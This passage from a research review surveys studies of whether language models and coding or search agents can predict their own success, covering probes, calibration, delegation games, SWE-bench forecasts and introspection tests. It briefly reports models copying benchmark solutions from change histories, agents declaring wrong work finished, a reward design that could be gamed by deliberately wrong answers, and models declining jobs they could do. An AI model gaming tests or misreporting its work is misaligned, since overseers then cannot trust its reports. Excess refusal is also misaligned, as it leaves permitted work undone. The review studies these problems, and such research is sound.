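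A model might also pass on questions just because they look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things go together after allowing for other factors. His controls included the question's topic, its length and, in the science set, its human-rated difficulty. For some models, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A score of 1 would mean that the model's choices matched its earlier right and wrong answers perfectly. Many models scored reliably above zero, and newer ones tended to score higher, but none scored above about 0.3 on any of the four question sets.

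This measure is strict because a model could follow its internal signal faithfully and still score badly if the signal was poor. Ackerman's second measure uses the spread of the model's probabilities across the answer options instead of correctness, and this spread is closer to the signal. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on that measure.

He suggests several reasons why the models did not do better. Some, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to give questions to the teammate even when it had a perfect record. Small changes of context also affected their answers. On questions they chose to answer, models gave a different answer from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. They also followed misleading cues, and several gave the teammate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only teams with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better than their stronger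 member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong (whether or not it was) and asked for a different one, without revealing the previous answer. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models change some answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the result with a neutral version, which described the earlier response as "lost in transmission". If a model changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, a score of 0.5.

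The best models scored about that. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choice, so Ackerman checked for signs of each. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini beat the neutral version on both multiple-choice sets in a way these strategies didn't explain. Other models did best at delegating, so anticipating an answer may be a separate skill from judging whether it will be right.

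Ackerman calls the ability limited because the effects are small, vary with the context and differ from what one would expect of people. For example, people seem to have a clearer sense of whether they know a fact than of whether they can reason something out, but he found no such difference in the models. He tested no human players, though, so the claim about people rests on introspection.

### Signals inside the model

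Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs of whether it will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity in one layer of a network just after it had read a question and before it began to answer. Each recording is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for questions the model went on to answer correctly, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is the position of its point along that line. This kind of tool is called a linear probe.

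In six open models, they built their probes on trivia questions and applied them unchanged to other kinds of question. The table gives AUROCs for the probe and for the confidence that Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of these models, stated as a percentage.

| Test questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.694 | 0.880 |
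| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| School maths word problems | 0.598 | 0.499 |

On factual questions, the model contained much more information about whether it would answer correctly than its stated confidence conveyed. The gap was wider in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence on trivia predicted its success no better than chance (0.502), while the probe reached 0.804.

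Researchers apply a probe from outside the model, so it can detect a signal that the model itself doesn't use. Some evidence suggests that these models do use the signal. Some of them occasionally replied "I don't know" without being invited to, and the questions they answered this way scored even lower on the probe than those they attempted and got wrong.

The probe failed on the maths word problems in every model, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and mathematical success differently. Another reason may be that success on a word problem depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activity, whereas the model has usually either stored a fact or not by then. If so, this kind of signal would be least useful for long tasks, where nearly all the steps have yet to be taken.

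Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that signals like this show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A model that has read almost nothing about an obscure person may invent a birthplace. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together. The second error comes from a strong association, and the model uses the same process when it correctly says that Obama studied in Chicago.

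To separate these errors, they put 12,293 factual questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then blocked information about the person or thing in the question from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as "associated" if this changed the answer probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as "unassociated" otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69.

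Both findings can be true because a probe's overall score depends on the mixture of errors. Its AUROC for separating right answers from all errors is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. In this model, 84% of errors were unassociated, so the best figures for each kind give roughly 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89, which would look like good self-knowledge. If 80% of the errors were associated, the same calculation would give 0.74. This is only a rough guide, because Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds. Models can therefore often detect that they have nothing stored about a subject, but they are poor at detecting errors that come from what they have stored.

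The mixture of errors probably changes with the subject and the model. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least-known subjects and 29% on the best-known. A more capable model stores more facts, so a larger share of its remaining errors might be hard to detect. This is a conjecture, since Cheang and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found their strongest signal in the largest model they tested.

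Training a model to decline questions runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained the Llama model to refuse questions that had led it to make unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had been getting right. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

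### Training a model to assess itself

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they know an answer. They put each trivia question to a model twice, in separate conversations: once for the answer and once to ask whether it knew the answer, yes or no. Their measure, d′, compares how often the model says yes to questions it gets right (the hit rate) with how often it says yes to questions it gets wrong (the false alarm rate):

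d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0. Park and colleagues treat 1 as a moderate score. The hit and false alarm rates in the table follow from their published percentages.

| Model | Right answers | Says it knows, when right | Says it knows, when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
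| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before training | 43% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after training | 42% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |

Newer models have since overtaken the three large commercial models, but all three were very capable, and each claimed to know the answer to at least half of the questions it got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results most often, 91% of the time, simply because it was usually right and nearly always answered yes. The share of missed questions that a model claimed to know is not quite the rate at which it would give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", because a model that answers yes in one conversation might still decline to answer the question in another.

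Park and colleagues trained the smaller, open models by making many copies of a model with slightly different connection strengths, scoring each copy and moving the model towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another for accurately saying whether it knew the answer. They rewarded right answers because a model scored only on the accuracy of its claims could do well by answering everything wrongly on purpose and saying it knew nothing.

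The smallest Qwen model shows the effect most clearly, because its trivia knowledge fell slightly during training. Afterward, it claimed it could answer just as many of the questions it got right, but less than half as many of those it got wrong. A slightly larger version, with 3 billion parameters, rose from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than all three commercial models, although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly. Park and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other question sets, other languages, and invented facts they had taught a model beforehand.

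A model that answers more questions correctly is therefore not necessarily better at judging its answers. But the comparison may make the small models look better at this than they are. They miss many questions on which they probably have no stored information, and Cheang and colleagues found those errors easy to detect. A model that misses only 7% of trivia questions may have few such errors left, and d′ does not adjust for this difference.

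## Can an AI agent tell which tasks it can complete?

A language model can answer a trivia question in one step, but an agent repairing a software project may read files, run commands and rewrite code over dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. To predict whether it will succeed, the agent has to account for work it has not yet done. Researchers have asked agents to estimate their chances of success before they start, while they work and after they finish. Most of these studies use programming tasks, because a computer can test the finished code and record a pass or a fail.

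### Forecasts before the first attempt

Barkan and colleagues started with 1,140 short Python exercises from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each exercise in a single attempt, much as P(IK) estimates whether a model will answer a question correctly. In the prompt, they warned that failing an exercise after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had each model attempt the exercises.

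Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell better than chance which exercises they would solve, as measured by AUROC. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC followed any trend as general capability rose. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC seemed to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

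### Nine job offers

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine jobs, one after another. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and a declined job earned nothing. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was told whether its program had passed. All its earlier jobs and results stayed in its context for later offers.

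The jobs came from two pools: 271 exercises that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. A sequence of nine jobs drawn from two pools can follow 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The researchers used each pattern once, so exactly half of the jobs were solvable. (They adjusted the pools slightly for two models that came out later.)

A model that accepts everything therefore earns 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = 0 on average. A model that knows exactly which jobs it can do accepts the solvable half and declines the rest, which earns 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50 a job, or $4.50 over all nine. In general, the average profit in dollars is

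0.5 × (a − b)

where a is the share of solvable jobs the model accepts and b is the share of unsolvable jobs it accepts.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. These models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer jobs, since their AUROCs improved only slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not improve at all.

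Declining jobs at random would not have helped, because it lowers a and b equally. But a model can rank jobs usefully and still not benefit from the ranking because all its estimates are high. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of success to four fifths of the solvable jobs and two fifths of the unsolvable ones, and 70% to the rest. If it accepts anything above 50%, it takes every job and earns nothing. If it raises its cut-off to 80%, it accepts 0.8 of the solvable jobs and 0.4 of the unsolvable ones, and earns 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = $0.20 a job. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases, because it has learned how far to discount its estimates without getting better at telling which jobs are hard.

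Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were rational given the chances of success they had stated. For each model, they looked for a cut-off in the stated chance that separated accepted jobs from declined ones, allowing it to vary with the profit so far. These cut-offs correctly predicted most decisions. They also implied that every model's choices favoured more money over less and avoided risk. So the decisions were roughly rational, and the poor results came from overly optimistic estimates. If a model gives an 80% chance to jobs it completes only half the time, its estimates imply an average profit of 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60 per job, but the actual average is zero.

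This test of rationality is fairly lenient, because the researchers chose the cut-offs to fit the decisions, and a model that accepts nearly everything will fit almost any low cut-off. All the models still gave average forecasts above 50% at the ninth offer, even those that had become much more selective. Barkan and colleagues attribute the growing caution to risk aversion, but the models' decisions may instead have reflected less confidence than their forecasts did.

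Two features of the design make the task easier than judging one's own abilities in ordinary work. Every original model could do the solvable jobs and none could do the rest, so a model could choose correctly by judging what is hard for models in general. The prompt also included a warning that failing an accepted job was a sign of overconfidence and that the model should be more judicious in future, although GPT-4.1 received the same warning and did not adjust.

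### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each a repair to a real software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. The models estimated their chance of eventual success after each call and again after submitting the repair. In the prompt, the researchers told them that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs.

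Most models' forecasts did not improve as the models became familiar with each task, contrary to the researchers' expectations. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs they would complete, which raised their AUROC. They then slowly gained confidence on repairs they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Several of them distinguished successful repairs from failed ones much better when they reviewed the submitted repair. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, were no better at forecasting than the others.

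*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, covers harder repairs from a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code in about four files. The study used 100 of these tasks and three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). A separate copy of the same model made each forecast of whether the repair would succeed. Before the repair, this copy could read the project but not run or change anything. During the repair it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished repair. In one version of this final review, it was prompted to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

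| When the forecast was due | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

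Gemini predicted it would complete almost all the repairs, but it completed only about a fifth. GPT and Claude were less overconfident, but after an ordinary review they still predicted they would complete more than twice as many repairs as they did.

The forecasts also barely separated good repairs from bad ones. Forecasts made before the work began had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. After an ordinary review, the AUROCs were slightly lower, at 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the forecaster initially gave the agent a 45% chance of success because the repair required knowing an exact setting name. After seeing a repair that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

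With only 22 to 35 successes per model, though, these AUROCs are very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the repair and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The data are consistent with both moderately good discrimination and none, so they cannot establish that looking at the finished repair makes a forecast worse.

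Confidence usually fell during the work, in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but a larger fall was not a reliable sign that a repair was going wrong. For GPT and Gemini, the size of the fall had no significant relationship to the outcome. For Claude, larger falls were weakly associated with success, with an average fall of 46 points on successful repairs and 38 on failed ones.

The Claude models in Barkan's experiment grew more confident as they worked, while this one grew less confident. The experiments used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecast. Barkan's models reported on work they were still doing, whereas Kaddour's forecasters looked at another agent's unfinished work, and their prompt asked about signs of confusion. Whether an agent seems to gain or lose confidence may depend a good deal on who makes the forecast and how the question is worded.

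### What a search for bugs adds

Prompting the forecaster to search for bugs lowered its forecasts by 12 to 15 points, which brought them closer to the actual success rates. The search might have turned up real problems, in which case confidence should fall most on the failed repairs. Or the prompt might have lowered confidence in all the repairs, whether or not they worked.

The second explanation fits GPT, whose confidence fell by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues compared the search for bugs with Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts each forecast using a simple curve fitted to past forecasts and results. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success within bands of similar confidence. GPT's error was 0.30 with the search for bugs and 0.01 with Platt scaling of its ordinary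 reviews.

The correction cannot improve the ranking, so an error of 0.01 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. GPT's original forecasts barely separated successes from failures, so most of the corrected ones are probably close to its overall success rate of 35%. In that case, GPT is much like an agent that gives every job the same accurate estimate. The correction also requires a record of results that somebody has already marked.

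For the other two models, searching for bugs may have helped distinguish failed repairs from successful ones. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. In one of the clearer cases, a failed repair added a field to a search with a one-line change. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

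Asking several models gives little protection against wrong predictions either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair was more likely to pass or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### When the marking is wrong

All these results depend on the benchmark grading the agent's work correctly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced software engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so working repairs fail. If an agent predicts success on such a task and writes a good repair, the benchmark records a failure and the agent looks overconfident.

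To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that the agents passed none of them. One method removes the broken tasks and divides each agent's successes by 70 instead of 100. A more generous method keeps all 100 tasks and gives each agent 30 extra successes, as though the agent had repaired every broken task correctly. The table compares both results with the forecasts after an ordinary review, assuming that removing the broken tasks doesn't change the average forecast.

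| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Published success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Success rate without the broken tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Overconfidence | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |
| Success rate with 30 extra successes | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Overconfidence | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

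All three agents are still overconfident under the most generous assumption. In a sample of 100, chance could easily explain GPT's and Claude's overconfidence, but Gemini's is too large to be explained by chance.

The true correction is probably smaller than 30 successes. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those percentage points, so these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. The three agents may well have passed some broken tasks too, and they surely didn't write a correct repair for every one they failed. Other faults make success rates too high. Some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' own change histories, and the ranking company Artificial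 Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Faulty marking also makes discrimination look worse than it is. Suppose that 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really good repairs, and that its forecasts for them looked just like its forecasts for the recorded successes. Comparing those two groups would give an AUROC of 0.5. The published 0.58 would then be an average:

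(30/65) × 0.5 + (35/65) × 0.65 = 0.58

So GPT's real AUROC could be about 0.65. This is still modest, but better than the published figure suggests.

SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used, has similar problems. OpenAI stopped recommending it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), partly because models had seen its tasks in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. Crediting an agent with all 82 would raise its success rate by at most 16 points, while contamination would have made its recorded success rate higher than it would be on new work. Neither problem explains why the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their forecasts rose while the tasks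 and recorded outcomes stayed the same.

If BigCodeBench contains faulty exercises, they could affect the contract experiment too. They would tend to end up among the exercises that every model failed, and a model that accepted one and wrote a good program would still lose its dollar.

### When confidence becomes informative

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that need long searches instead of code. Their agents looked for obscure facts on the web in English and Chinese, and answered expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents used five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. They could make up to 80 tool calls per task and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

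At the end of a run, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60. Even nine tenths of the way through, all were below 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how often the agents change direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and gave confidence scores of 70% and 65%. It soon abandoned those searches and found the answer by combining the ambassador and Nobel clues, so the early scores were for searches that had no bearing on the outcome. On the English web searches, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

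Confidence tracked correctness much better after the agent's last change of direction than before it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the steps after the last change are also the latest steps, when the agent has the most evidence. An agent also can't tell, when it changes direction, whether it will do so again. Command-line work gives the explanation some further support. In that work, an agent's actions alter files and are harder to abandon, changes of direction are less common, and three of the models already had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

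The agents' final confidence scores separated successes from failures well, but they were too high. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while the success rate was about 31%. A user could still use the final scores to decide which answers to throw away. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents that restarted after finishing with low confidence got more right answers in the same number of steps than agents that stopped to reflect every time their confidence dipped.

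These agents could judge their finished work much better than Kaddour's could, probably in part because they could check their answers. An agent that has found a page about the right headmaster can compare it with each clue in the question. Kaddour's forecasters had to judge whether code would pass tests they could not see, without running it. So the end of a task is a good time to ask for a forecast only if the agent has evidence by then of whether it succeeded. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, found that failures typically begin early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

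### Newer models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, to forecast their success on command-line tasks from two benchmarks. The models saw only the task descriptions when forecasting. Each then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its real chance of success than a single attempt. All three were overconfident on both benchmarks. The table shows results for the easier benchmark, with forecasts calculated from the published gaps between forecast and actual success rates.

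| Model | Success rate per attempt | Average forecast | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 85% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, compared with 22 and 38 for the small models. But a model that succeeds 73% of the time can be overconfident by at most 27 points, while one that succeeds 42% of the time can be overconfident by up to 58. GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B were both overconfident by about half the maximum possible for them. As agents become more capable, their overconfidence on a given benchmark must eventually shrink, even if they never get better at forecasting what they can do.

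The forecasts are also closer to the last column than to the first. This may be a coincidence, but it shows how much an estimate of one's own ability depends on the resources allowed. Qwen's forecast of 80% is far too high for one attempt and slightly too low for 32. But if an agent gets 32 attempts, someone still has to pick out a successful one. When Qwen chose among its own attempts, its choices succeeded only 54% of the time.

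*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested whether ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could recognise their own failures, but did not ask them for forecasts. Each agent received 20 programming requests in a row, each building on the code it had left behind, and reported a request as finished when it thought it was. Hidden tests then checked the result, but the agent was not told.

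When the existing code was sound, the agents completed roughly 95% of requests. An agent that declared every request finished would therefore be overconfident by only about five percentage points. But an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents actually completed a whole chain, without missing a request or breaking earlier work, in about 39% of attempts.

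Cuadron and Gupta tested whether the agents could spot the failures by having each model review 2,180 finished programs, half of them wrong. The models judged 53% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. So even very capable recent models can succeed often, and hence show little overconfidence, while being almost unable to tell which of their results are wrong.

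The agents could sometimes fix errors they hadn't found on their own, once they were told that something was wrong. After one message that verification had failed, they repaired between 28% and 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the message.

### Agents that underestimate themselves

No model in these studies underestimated its chances on average before starting work, but underestimates appeared later. Three quarters of the way through its repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chances at 17%, when its actual success rate was 27%. If the agents should have been credited with 30 more successes, GPT's and Claude's forecasts after searching for bugs would also be too low, by 4 and 10 points. In both cases the prompt had directed the forecaster's attention to possible problems. The three strict reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test made the same kind of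 mistake, rejecting about half of all correct programs, including some written by the same model as the reviewer.

Such underestimates are still the exception. Across all the forecasts in Kaddour's study, agents gave the repair at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of the cases where it failed, and a chance below 30% in only 11% of the cases where it succeeded.

Underestimation is also harder to notice in practice. When an agent accepts a job and fails, the failure is recorded, but when it declines a job it could have done, there is usually no result to correct it. In the contract experiment, a model never learned whether it could have solved the jobs it declined. It could become more cautious after losses, but had no way to learn that it had become too cautious. An agent that learned about itself only from the jobs it accepted could therefore underestimate the range of tasks it can do.

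### Training agents on their results

Most of these studies relied on prompts alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent's confidence directly. The agent attempted each task several times in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it acts through text. It stated its confidence at each step, and a scoring rule gave it a higher reward the closer that confidence was to the final outcome. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

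The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Ordinary AUROCs combine these two abilities, because they compare successes and failures across all tasks. The second ability is the useful one for deciding when to start again, but a claim of generality needs only the first, since it concerns the share of tasks an agent can do. However, the agent learned this from repeated attempts at household tasks whose results the simulator supplied. An agent that claims to be general would also have to judge kinds of task for which it has no results.

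## Does a model know itself better than an outside observer does?

When a coding agent estimates that it has a 70% chance of completing a repair, the estimate may draw on information only the agent has, or just on the fact that the repair looks fairly easy, which anyone who reads the project could see. If an outsider with the same evidence predicts the agent's successes equally well, the agent's forecasts add nothing to its test results, and testers could just as well ask another model. If the agent predicts its own successes better, it has privileged access to something relevant, and its forecasts could help testers estimate its performance on tasks they have not had time to run.

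### Comparing self-prediction with outside prediction

To test for privileged access, researchers have two models predict how one of them, the target, will behave. Both models must get the same information, including examples of the target's past behaviour. Otherwise, the target could do better only because it had more information about its past behaviour. Researchers also need to check how well the target predicts other models, since it may be better at prediction in general.

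In *Looking Inward*, the usual starting point, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. The first models still predicted themselves better, and the team concluded that they had privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) describe the method in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

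The models needed special training to do this, and the advantage was often limited to simple tasks. A model might also succeed by working out its reply and reading off the second character. This takes little computation when the reply is short, but an agent that predicted the result of a long repair by working through every step would have done most of the repair already.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

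Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage without training models to predict themselves. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. An observer, which was another model, then predicted what the first model would say about a patient who differed in one or two details. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

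(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations score about 33%, because accuracy rose by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points. Over 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, the models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives averages for the three best models in each family.

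| Model family | Score with own explanations | Score with another model's explanations | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is statistically significant in every family, but the outsiders' explanations gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. For an observer that starts at 70% accuracy, an advantage of three points means about one more correct prediction per hundred. Some of the advantage may come from the written reasoning that most of these models produce before they answer, which the outsiders did not see. The Gemma models, which do not produce such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

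Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into predicting wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Similarity can look like self-access

Song and colleagues argue that a model can predict its own behaviour well without inspecting itself, much as a woman may predict her twin sister's taste in food by consulting her own. A model's answers to questions about language and its ordinary use of language come from the same training, so they will tend to match even if the model never inspects how it uses language. Its answers will match the behaviour of a differently trained model less well. To show self-access, a model therefore has to predict itself better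 than it predicts a very similar model. Mayne's experiment doesn't test this, because the outside explanations always came from other model families.

Song's team tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in the random values from which their training began. The researchers used pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. They measured how much more probable each model found one sentence, S₁, than the other, S₂:

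log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model can access its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

The models usually chose the right sentence by both measures. But even within a single model, the strength of preference on one measure correlated at most 0.25 with the strength on the other. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same results. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words so that the models could not agree merely by knowing the right answer.

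These results are evidence against self-access in models not specially trained for it. The comparison with near-twins has a weakness, though, because self-access can reveal less when two models' probabilities are closer, and models that differed only in their starting values had almost the same probabilities. The team also acknowledges that larger commercial models might do better.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition of introspection, which requires a model to learn about its internal state by a method more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he has not introspected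 by this definition, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues applied this to a model's temperature setting, which makes its word choice more varied when set higher. Earlier researchers had suggested that a model could introspect on this setting by writing a sentence about elephants and judging whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues gave the task to two GPT and two Gemini models, asking for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models shown the same prompt and sentence guessed the setting as well as the model that wrote it, and none did better than chance.

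Temperature is a hard test of self-access, however, because the software normally applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network therefore has no direct record of the setting. A model could detect the setting only by checking whether its own earlier words were less probable than usual.

### Concepts injected into a network

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether its Claude models could detect a concept he had added to their internal activity. To find the pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded a model's activity when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the activity in one layer of the network while the model answered a new prompt. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts, and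 asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out what was happening by reading its own words. In one reply that failed this test, the model denied noticing anything, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

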